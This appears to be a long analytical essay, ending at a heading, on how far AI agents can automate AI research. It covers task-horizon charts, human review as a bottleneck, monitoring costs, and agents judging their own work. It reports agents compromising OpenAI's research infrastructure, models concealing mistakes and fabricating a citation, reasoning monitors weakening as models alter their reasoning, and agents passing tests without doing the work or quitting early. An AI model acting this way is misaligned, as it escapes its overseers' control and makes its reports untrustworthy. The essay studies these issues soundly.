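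METR's task lengths also have errors. Witkin argues that the human completion times behind them come from a very small and biased sample of METR staff's peers. The problem may be worse for newer tasks that are too long for many people to try, because METR has to rely more on estimates.

### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this gap undermines the best-known reason to expect superhuman AI soon. Forecasters extend a line on METR's chart, and by next year the line reaches tasks that would take people years. Naam thinks the line overstates both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

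Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five points on Epoch AI's capability index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so forecasters can use the index to estimate the horizon of a model METR has never tested. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in a similar way and estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. OpenAI says its best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of Epoch AI's index since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double every 3.7 months, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. The method seems to predict benchmark results well, but Naam objects that it predicts only benchmark results.

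Naam then argues that benchmarks favour tasks whose results can be checked. Few people at METR would disagree, so the dispute is about how large the bias is. Naam credits METR with trying to fix the problem in the update it published the same day as his essay. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

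Using OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data would give because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. From the capability index, forecasters would infer horizons of roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

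The adjustment makes Naam's estimate fairer to the agents, but it doesn't account for the difference between experts and newcomers. Naam acknowledges that difference and replies that 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are larger than the tenfold allowance. They are, but if the full allowance applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, which is much less damaging to the forecasts. He also acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned that real tasks might lag well behind the benchmark. The choice of 80% also affects the result, since the rough gap at 50% is 18-fold rather than 33-fold.

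Even a large gap between horizons on the benchmark and on real tasks would mainly delay the forecast scenarios, as long as the gap stayed constant. Naam points out that a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. If horizons on real tasks doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on the benchmark, they would reach the benchmark's current level in about two years. Naam's conclusion therefore depends mainly on his claim that the gap is growing.

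For this he uses only OpenAI's figures, since Google has published figures for only one period. He finds that between June and October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. The rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates supports this finding. Over the seven months from March, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3, compared with about 3.8 at the benchmark's pace.

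At a 50% success rate, the same calculation gives a horizon that grew 2.6 times, or doubled about every five months. This is fast, but slower than the growth on the benchmark, so the gap is still growing. Someone who accepts all of OpenAI's data can therefore describe agents' progress on real work as nearly flat or as exponential, depending on the success rate they choose.

Each choice suits a different use of agents. An engineer who wants to launch an expensive training run without checking the settings needs an agent that succeeds much more than 80% of the time. A researcher who asks an agent for a faster version of a program can test the result in a minute, so an agent that succeeds half the time is still useful. Research includes plenty of both kinds of work, but Naam's 80% is closer to the success rate a company would need before letting agents work without review.

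The 80% horizon also depends heavily on the work that agents do worst. In the imagined mix of monitoring and serving code, the average success rate was 52%. If agents failed three quarters of the serving-code tasks, however short, the average could never reach 80%, no matter how good they became at monitoring. Slow growth in the 80% horizon may mean that agents are improving quickly at most work but slowly at a few kinds. That slow progress would still delay full automation, which requires agents to do those kinds of work too.

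Agents can also be a good substitute for human help even if they often fail when working alone. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The sample is small and comes from a company that sells such models. But the preference makes sense if failed attempts waste little time, since an agent, unlike an engineer, can try again within minutes.

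Six more months of OpenAI's data would test Naam's main claim. If the trends since March continue, by April 2027 the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks will be about five hours and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes. If the 80% horizon instead starts to grow at the benchmark's pace, it will be above 50 minutes by then, and the gap will have stopped growing.

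## Human direction and review as a limit on speed

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Researchers had to fix or redo the rest. They also had to describe every task and look at every result. How much agents speed up research depends on how much of this human time a company can do without.

People choose the problem an agent works on, steer the agent while it works, check the result, and authorize actions with serious consequences, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model. A person may do one of these jobs because models do it badly, or because the company doesn't want a model to do it. If the research would get worse without that person, the limit is the models' ability, and better models will ease it. If the research would go just as well but the company would lose control it wants to keep, the limit is the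 company's own decision, which it could reverse quickly.

### Ability or permission

The companies themselves report that their models lack ability in choosing problems. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in choosing goals. Anthropic's staff, working with Claude, now come up with far more projects than the company can pursue, so the valuable skill is choosing among them.

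OpenAI has given both reasons at different times. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that in March 2026 Jakub Pachocki was happy to let models do experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but would not let a model "take the reins and design the whole thing". In June he and Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a reason that would still apply if models improved. They wrote that full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people's long-term role would include "deciding what is worth doing". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* leaves open whether the reasons for this change were technical or social. A company gives up nothing by promising that people will keep choosing while its models choose badly, so the promise will mean more once the models choose well. Google already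 lets agents pick some experiments for its next model, which suggests that the limit on single experiments is partly what companies permit.

Steering is more clearly a matter of ability. Agents are allowed to finish a debugging job alone, but most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still needed someone to step in. Anthropic's staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged those sessions, so the increase is more credible than the percentages themselves.

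Anthropic also tested directly how well models can steer research. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had set off on an unproductive detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview gave the better answer 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 others, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both figures are right, a model would beat the researcher more often than not only if researchers went astray at more than two thirds of such moments. This evidence, from the spring, suggests that models are more useful for a second opinion than as a replacement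 for the researcher.

People check results largely because they have to. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents submit as complete can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. How well a model could do this checking, especially on long tasks, is a separate question.

Requiring people to authorize decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, slows research mainly when they refuse or when gathering the evidence for approval takes weeks. Approving a training run takes minutes, and the decisions reserved for people are few compared with the thousands of results that someone has to check.

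### Who had the ideas

For OpenAI's November report, researchers named the main ideas behind two recent models and said where each had come from. According to Infobae, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said models had only helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, the same group said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both models.

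This is good evidence that people supplied most of the ideas, but weaker evidence of how much the models contributed, because it relies on what researchers remember and whom they choose to credit. A list of main ideas also omits the small decisions that determine whether an idea works. Without the suggested change, the second researcher's idea might have failed, as many others did, but in a simple count it would still be a human idea.

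The answers probably also describe an earlier stage of agent use. An idea needs months of testing before it goes into a large model, so many of the ideas in a September release must date from the spring or earlier, when OpenAI's median researcher hardly used agents. This makes the change between the two models interesting, although it affected only one of the groups. One pre-training researcher, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, claimed to be better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

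### How much time delegation saves

Suppose a researcher specifies a task, gives it to an agent and reviews what comes back. If the agent failed, she does the task by hand. On average,

expected human time = specifying + reviewing + (1 − success rate) × doing it by hand

If a person needs six hours to do a task by hand, but half an hour to specify it for a model and one hour to review the result, the speed-up is six hours divided by the expected human time when using the model.

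| Success rate | Specifying and reviewing | Redoing failures | Total human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.5 hours | 5.2 hours | 6.7 hours | 0.9 |
| 35% | 1.5 hours | 3.9 hours | 5.4 hours | 1.1 |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1.5 hours | 0 | 1.5 hours | 4 |

Delegation breaks even at a success rate of 25%. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 13% of tasks of about this length, so delegating them would have lost a researcher time on average. By October the rate was 35%, and delegating would have saved a little time. This fits the timing of the boom in agent use at OpenAI, though the half hour and the hour used in this example are invented numbers.

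Even with an agent that never fails, the speed-up can't exceed 4 unless specifying or reviewing takes less time. With no review, the ceiling would be 12. Longer tasks raise the ceiling only if the time people spend specifying and reviewing grows more slowly than the work. A 40-hour task that took two hours to specify and three to review would have a ceiling of 8, but if those steps took ten hours in total, the ceiling would still be 4.

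At a 35% success rate, redoing failed tasks takes 3.9 of the 5.4 hours and review takes one, although people often call review the bottleneck. Cutting the review to 15 minutes would raise the speed-up only from 1.1 to 1.3, about as much as raising the success rate to 50%. Review takes longer than redoing failed tasks once the success rate passes 83%. By its own measure, Anthropic was approaching that rate in May, which may help explain why it was already worried about review.

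The formula treats a failed attempt as worthless, although half-finished work often helps, and it assumes that the reviewer recognizes every failure. It ignores the cost of computing and the effort of switching between tasks. It also leaves out help during a task, which OpenAI's researchers often give. If another 35% of tasks succeed after an hour of help, the researcher redoes only 30% by hand. She then spends about 3.7 hours per task on average, and the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 1.6. In this example, an hour of steering saves six hours of redoing the work.

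### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Companies have seen the human limit most clearly in code review. Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents can now produce a thousand lines in seconds, and people read no faster than before. Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code began moving through the company.

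Anthropic responded with an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed code changes before engineers merge them. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all got past Anthropic's existing checks, which is good evidence that the reviewer adds something. But the test is poor evidence that the reviewer could replace people, because it doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch would get past the reviewer. It also doesn't measure false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

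A software company outside the AI industry has gone further in replacing human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

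| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The increase to 2.09 times the baseline comes from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. It includes company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI use itself is lower, at 1.46 times. They consider even this closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

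Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review. The company therefore got past this limit by reading a smaller share of its code, and its reviewers didn't get faster at careful reading.

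The quality figures show no sudden collapse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He et al. call the merge rate essentially flat, though the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. They also warn that reverts miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. Mistakes in AI research can be even harder to notice. A bad change to a customer service product may cause a crash that prompts someone to undo the change, but a team may build on a wrong experimental conclusion for months because nothing crashes.

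Studies of public software projects give mixed evidence on how much review slows agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. That comparison controls for the author, the month and the size of the change, whereas the agents in the public projects may have had smaller and simpler tasks. Some code also merges quickly because nobody else looks at it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

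Two OpenAI researchers describe the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people had little choice but to ask a second Astra to read what the first one produced, and that this was recent. These are two people's impressions, but Bodkin and colleagues also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. If this is typical, the hour of review in the six-hour example is already shrinking.

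### Does review have to remain the bottleneck?

Oversight may not always set the pace, because each company decides for itself whether a person must review work before it counts. The software company changed its rules within a year, and its output doubled. A critic can argue that agents produce more every month while people read no faster, but this limits speed only if companies keep requiring a person to review all the work.

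The essay *the final bottleneck* compares software with the textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn the constraint, and faster spinning then shifted it to fibre. Each time, people worked to relieve the new constraint. That precedent suggests they will try to automate review next, as they have begun to do. The comparison is flawed, however, because a mill owner could see whether a new machine made good yarn, but if an automated reviewer misses an error, there may be nobody left to notice.

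Companies don't have to settle this for all work at once. Suppose a review takes one hour and would catch any failure. It pays for itself if

(1 − success rate) × hours lost to an uncaught failure > 1

When an agent succeeds 80% of the time, review is worthwhile if an uncaught failure would waste more than five hours. At 99%, the threshold is 100 hours. A company can therefore stop reviewing plots and small scripts long before it stops reviewing the settings of a month-long training run. As agents become more reliable, human review should narrow to the decisions where a mistake would waste the most time, which are far fewer. This is the best reason to doubt that review will hold back research as a whole.

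Running many agents per person helps less than it seems. In the six-hour example, each task takes an hour and a half of the researcher's time even if the agent never fails, so she can handle about five tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents she has. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers run at least sixteen agents at once. If each agent delivered one result a day, a researcher running sixteen would have half an hour to specify and review each result. In practice, many of these agents are subagents, whose results go to another agent.

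Extra agents help most when they attempt the same task and an automatic test can identify a correct answer. If four agents each have a 35% chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%. The researcher's speed-up rises from 1.1 to 2.3 if the test finds the correct answer and she reviews only that result, but it stays at 1.1 if she has to review all four herself. The 82% is optimistic because copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, but the example shows why many agents speed up checkable tasks much more than messy ones.

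Companies could also review a random sample of results. If a fraction f of all results is faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many checks companies would need.

| Share that would fail | Checks for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

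A few dozen random checks can reveal that a research group has a serious problem, but they miss most of the faulty results. If 5% of 1,000 results are faulty, 90 random checks will find about four or five of the 50. Sampling suits work in which faults are common and each does little harm, because finding a few leads the company to fix the process that causes them. It is unlikely to catch a single mistake that ruins a large training run.

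Bodkin and colleagues want to use sampling to test whether researchers understand their own work, which is more demanding than finding bugs. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody could explain an important part without AI help, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. Reviewing only a few projects would save the auditors time, but all researchers would have to spend more time making sure they understood their work in case an auditor chose it.

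The proposal depends on the view that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless, which is too strong as a general rule. Programmers have approved compiled machine code for decades without reading it, because compilers have proved reliable. But agents, unlike compilers, sometimes misinterpret a request or find a way to pass a test without doing the work. A company that stops understanding its AI's work may also find it hard to start again. In randomized experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Shen and Tamkin found that developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The formula overestimates the value of an hour of review by someone who is out of practice.

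### Review kept for safety

Some oversight would remain even if agents stopped making ordinary mistakes. A success rate doesn't measure harm, and an agent that completes 99% of its tasks could still do something harmful in the other 1%, or while succeeding. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Safety measures such as oversight use computing power and people's time, and sometimes delay work by weeks.

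Computing is the easiest requirement of monitoring to estimate. *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian article on OpenAI's statements, reports that monitoring can use about 20% as much computing as the work it checks. With a fixed computing budget, a company that monitored all its agents at this rate could run about 17% fewer of them. That reduction is noticeable, but having people do the same job would be a much larger burden. At OpenAI's 46 agent-hours per researcher per day, even six minutes of checking per agent-hour would take each researcher more than four and a half hours a day.

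The time OpenAI's researchers documented on safety and alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, also grew by 77% between January and September. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and to existing staff changing projects, and says the growth picked up after July. Moving researchers from other projects slows capability research, whereas hiring mainly costs money. Some of the safety work may also make agents reliable enough to need less supervision later.

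The restrictions of summer 2026 are the clearest case of safety review slowing research. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system, then restored it with much tighter limits. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Until early August, most of the computing for experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the safety improvements. When OpenAI restricted Astra further, researchers could still use other models, so the limits slowed work on the strongest models much more than research in general.

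Two weeks is about 4% of a year, a small loss compared with the near-doubling of pace that METR measured at Anthropic. Repeated or open-ended pauses would slow research far more. Pachocki accepted this kind of limit in September, writing that scaling AI "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety" and that automated research must keep people involved, according to Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*. He also said that one of the main forms of monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, is becoming less dependable as models get better at altering that reasoning. If it stops working, companies will have to find another automatic check, return to much slower human review, or let agents run with less oversight. Competition would push them toward less oversight, since dropping the hour of review in the six-hour example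 triples the maximum speed-up.

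## Whether models can judge their own long work

A company can safely drop the hour of human review only if something else separates good results from bad ones. The cheapest option is to have the agent that did the work judge it. *Self-evaluation* is a model's judgement of whether its own work is correct, complete and worth continuing. Suppose an agent spends two days testing a new training recipe and measures a small gain. It has to decide whether the gain is real, whether it has run enough tests to report it, and whether to spend a third day on this recipe or try another.

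A company can score some of an agent's work without relying on the agent's judgement, by using something the agent doesn't control, such as a stopwatch, a proof checker or test problems it has never seen. The company can also have a second model review the work. The reviewer is often a fresh copy of the same model, which has no memory of doing the work but has had the same training, so its check is less independent than it looks.

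People who doubt that agents can do long research alone often argue that models are bad at judging their own work. In their view, long research tasks rarely come with an automatic score, so an agent has to judge its own progress. Its misjudgments let mistakes accumulate, and autonomous work fails more often the longer it runs. This argument is weaker if many long tasks do have a score, if another model can judge the work usefully, or if models judge their own work better than critics assume.

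### What catching an error is worth

An agent can make many mistakes and still finish a long project if it finds and repairs them. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error that ruins the result unless the agent repairs it. An agent that catches none of its errors succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%.

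| Steps in the project | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 14% |

Repairing nine in ten errors therefore allows a project to be ten times as long with about the same chance of success. Without these repairs, a developer would need a model that makes a tenth as many errors to achieve the same result.

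The agent also has to repair the errors it notices. If it notices nine in ten but repairs only a third of those, 70% of its errors remain, and its chance of getting through the 100 steps is 24%.

The calculation is crude because many errors are harmless and others are obvious, such as a program crash. Self-evaluation matters most for harmful errors that are hard to notice, such as test problems leaking into the training data.

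An agent's judgement of its own work can filter the results it hands in. OpenAI's agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. Suppose that, at the same rate, agents produce 2,000 results of which 700 are correct, and that their self-checks accept 95% of the correct ones, or 665. How reliable the accepted work is then depends on how many of the 1,300 wrong results the checks also accept.

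| Wrong results accepted | All results accepted | Share of accepted results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 520 (40%) | 1,185 | 56% |
| 260 (20%) | 925 | 72% |
| 65 (5%) | 730 | 91% |

With the weakest judge, the agents accept 59% of their own work, although only 35% is right. A company that counted accepted results as successes would badly overestimate how often its agents succeed. The harm grows when later work builds on earlier results. If a project depends on five accepted results and errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 6% with the weakest judge and 63% with the strictest.

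A weak judge does less harm when the agents are good. If 80% of the results were correct, a judge could accept 40% of the wrong ones and 90% of the results it accepted would still be correct. For tasks of a given length, a less accurate judge is therefore enough when the agents are better, though people tend to give better agents longer tasks.

A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the model that accepts 40% of its own wrong results is paired with an equally good reviewer, and both must approve each result. If the two fail independently, only 16% of wrong results get through, and 75% of the accepted work is correct. But if the reviewer misses most of the same errors and accepts 80% of the wrong results that the first model accepted, 32% get through. Then 60% of the accepted work is correct, up from only 56% without the reviewer.

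Two models can share errors because they learned the same false fact in training or because an ambiguous instruction misleads both. A reviewer that reads only the author's write-up also misses whatever the author left out, such as a failed run. Using a fresh copy of the same model as the reviewer removes the influence of the author's earlier reasoning but leaves these other problems. A model from another company may help more if it approaches problems differently. One user quoted by thezvi says Google's Gemini Neon does, and advises anyone who built a codebase with Claude Opus to ask Neon to critique it. This is only one person's impression.

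### Agents that rejected their own papers

The best test of self-evaluation on open-ended research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from the summer of 2026. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but that were not yet public. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers, and researchers who had spent months on the same questions could grade the results. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

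One paper was about how to describe and control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has processed before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different companies. They could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a copy of the model that was given only the finished PDF and the conference's review form.

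The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including debugging crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand, 9 had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could work.

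The agents' own reviewer mostly agreed with the human graders. It never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It also pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work, which is almost exactly Nguyen's objection. So a copy of a model can find serious faults in that model's work, even though both had the same training.

The agents then used the verdicts poorly. They narrowed their claims and added caveats until the papers were honest but had little to offer. The problem came partly from the reviews, which mixed fatal flaws with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents relied too much on the most lenient one and cited its approval in their final reports. This resembles the case in which an agent notices nine in ten errors and repairs a third of them, except that here the agents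 left the worst errors in place.

The agents had made those errors early. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other considered six approaches and had discarded them all by the fourteenth hour, with more than 100 hours left. It dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and failing such a test is a poor reason to drop an idea. If a good idea shows a visible effect in a small test only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea that fails its first test will lose 70% of its good ones. Because these agents began with their most ambitious ideas, they lost those first.

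Neither agent started over, though each could have launched a fresh copy with no record of the failed attempts. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again.

The length of the run seems to have made the agents' judgement worse. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the software condenses older material into summaries. Kirgis and colleagues blame this for what they call instruction drift, in which the agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early in the run but later ignored them. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

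On smaller questions the agents checked their work well. Five times a subagent invented or misreported a result, and each time the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check, found the problem. When a replication seemed to overturn the negative finding in the paper on tables, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. In these cases the agent could compare the claim with something definite, such as a number in a log, but there is no such record to check when deciding whether a research direction is dead.

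### How far to trust the two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some leading members of the team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity or from fixation on early conclusions.

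These biases probably affected the explanation of the failures more than the verdicts. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the borderline, and the agents' own reviewer, which had no stake in the debate, also rejected these papers.

The design may have caused some of the failure. It required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which could have pushed them toward a long negative result.

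The praise for the AI reviewer calls for more caution. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A proper test would include good papers as well. The reviewer also seems to have been too mild, since it mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear reject. In separate tests on standard benchmarks, the same team found that frontier models were succeeding more often but were still poor at telling their successes from their failures.

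Most of the failures recurred when the team repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex software. Sol also managed its money badly, but in the opposite way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing. After some pilot runs, the team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup. Fable made broad changes based on a single case, the same kind of mistake the research agents made.

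The team summarized the study in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A reader commented on the summary that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model. The Codex run tests this only in part, because the team spent less effort tuning that setup. Companies have also released stronger models since. The journalist Kelsey Piper, also quoted by thezvi, says that Gemini Neon and its sibling Carbon pick out the valuable parts of an experiment's results and suggest further work she hadn't thought of. That is a fair reason to expect a better result from a repeat of the study, but nobody has reported one yet.

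### Work that only looks finished

OpenAI's researchers describe similar weaknesses in daily work. They rate AI below themselves at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Infobae reports that some of them told the company that agents produce "AI slop", poor work that somebody has to review closely before the team scales it up. These complaints cover far more work than the two papers do, but they are much weaker evidence, because nobody scored the judgements and researchers comparing AI's judgement with their own are hardly neutral. They also probably remember an agent's bad work more easily than its good work.

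Models also sometimes fail to report mistakes they have found. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways. Scripps News lists concealed mistakes and a fabricated citation among them. Better error detection would not prevent concealment, because a model that hides an error has already detected it. Since an agent may hide errors, a company also can't measure how well it evaluates its own work just by asking whether it succeeded.

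We can't tell from six incidents how common concealment is, because OpenAI's agents run a vast number of sessions and the company could disclose only the cases it had found. In the two NeurIPS experiments, Kirgis and colleagues read the raw records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too quickly.

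Stopping too early is a more common problem. The software that METR uses for long runs prompts agents to continue until they have used a large allowance of tokens, because they often declare a task complete before they have tried very hard. According to a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents improve small language models, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. This failure of self-evaluation is the easiest to fix, since a simple loop can restart the agent. But the loop doesn't help the agent use the extra time well, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiments spent much of theirs adding caveats.

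### Long work with an outside score

The main evidence against the argument is that agents have also done long work well. In almost all of these cases, something other than the agent scored the work.

METR has proposed measuring such work by its *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a result by the same amount. The agent would improve it more on a smaller budget, and the person would on a larger one. Unlike a time horizon, this measure includes the cost of computing and counts partial improvement.

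METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It calculated from interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates that people need about 16 hours to cut the training time by 1%, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave each agent up to five days and $10,000, including the cost of experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5%, and its expenditure horizon was $3,300. GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1%, and its horizon was $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost $1,000 in human work, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

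Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, also seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran their final programs. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest will keep some that only looked faster by chance. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If an agent made 650 changes that did nothing and timed each one once, the best would still look about three standard deviations faster than average. METR told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, and afterwards reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times itself. Even when it can measure speed directly, an agent has to judge whether a faster time reflects a real improvement. The newer models kept gains that survived METR's reruns, so this judgement has improved.

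Timing the runs also doesn't show whether a speedup comes from a useful improvement or a trick. The score kept the agents working for days, but a person still had to judge their ideas. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to merge, but those accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected, for example, the idea of no longer updating part of the network once the model was very close to the target score. The idea has some merit, but the agent had fitted it too closely to this one contest. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", with exceptions such as GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by measuring how long each step took.

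Anthropic's 800-hour safety project has the same structure. Its agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision, and each attempt's score was based on the trained model's performance. Kirgis and colleagues class it as long work with an automatic score. The agents did better than two people who had spent far less time on the problem. The project is good evidence that agents with a score and many parallel attempts can keep making progress, but it provides little evidence about how they would judge work that had no external score.

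Anthropic's test of research detours comes closer to that question, because the next step in a research session has no automatic score. A Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, but that judge may favor suggestions that resemble its own. It saw how the session ended, which gave it some outside evidence, but it couldn't see what would have happened if the researcher had followed Mythos Preview's suggestion.

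Mythos was also looking at someone else's wrong approach. The agents in the NeurIPS experiments needed to abandon their own after hours of work, and didn't. Both results could be right if models are better at recognizing other people's wrong approaches than their own. One could test this by giving a fresh copy of the model the first ten hours of those agents' records and asking it what to do next. If the copy recommended starting over, a company could get better judgement by bringing in a new copy from time to time.

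### A proof of 17 million lines

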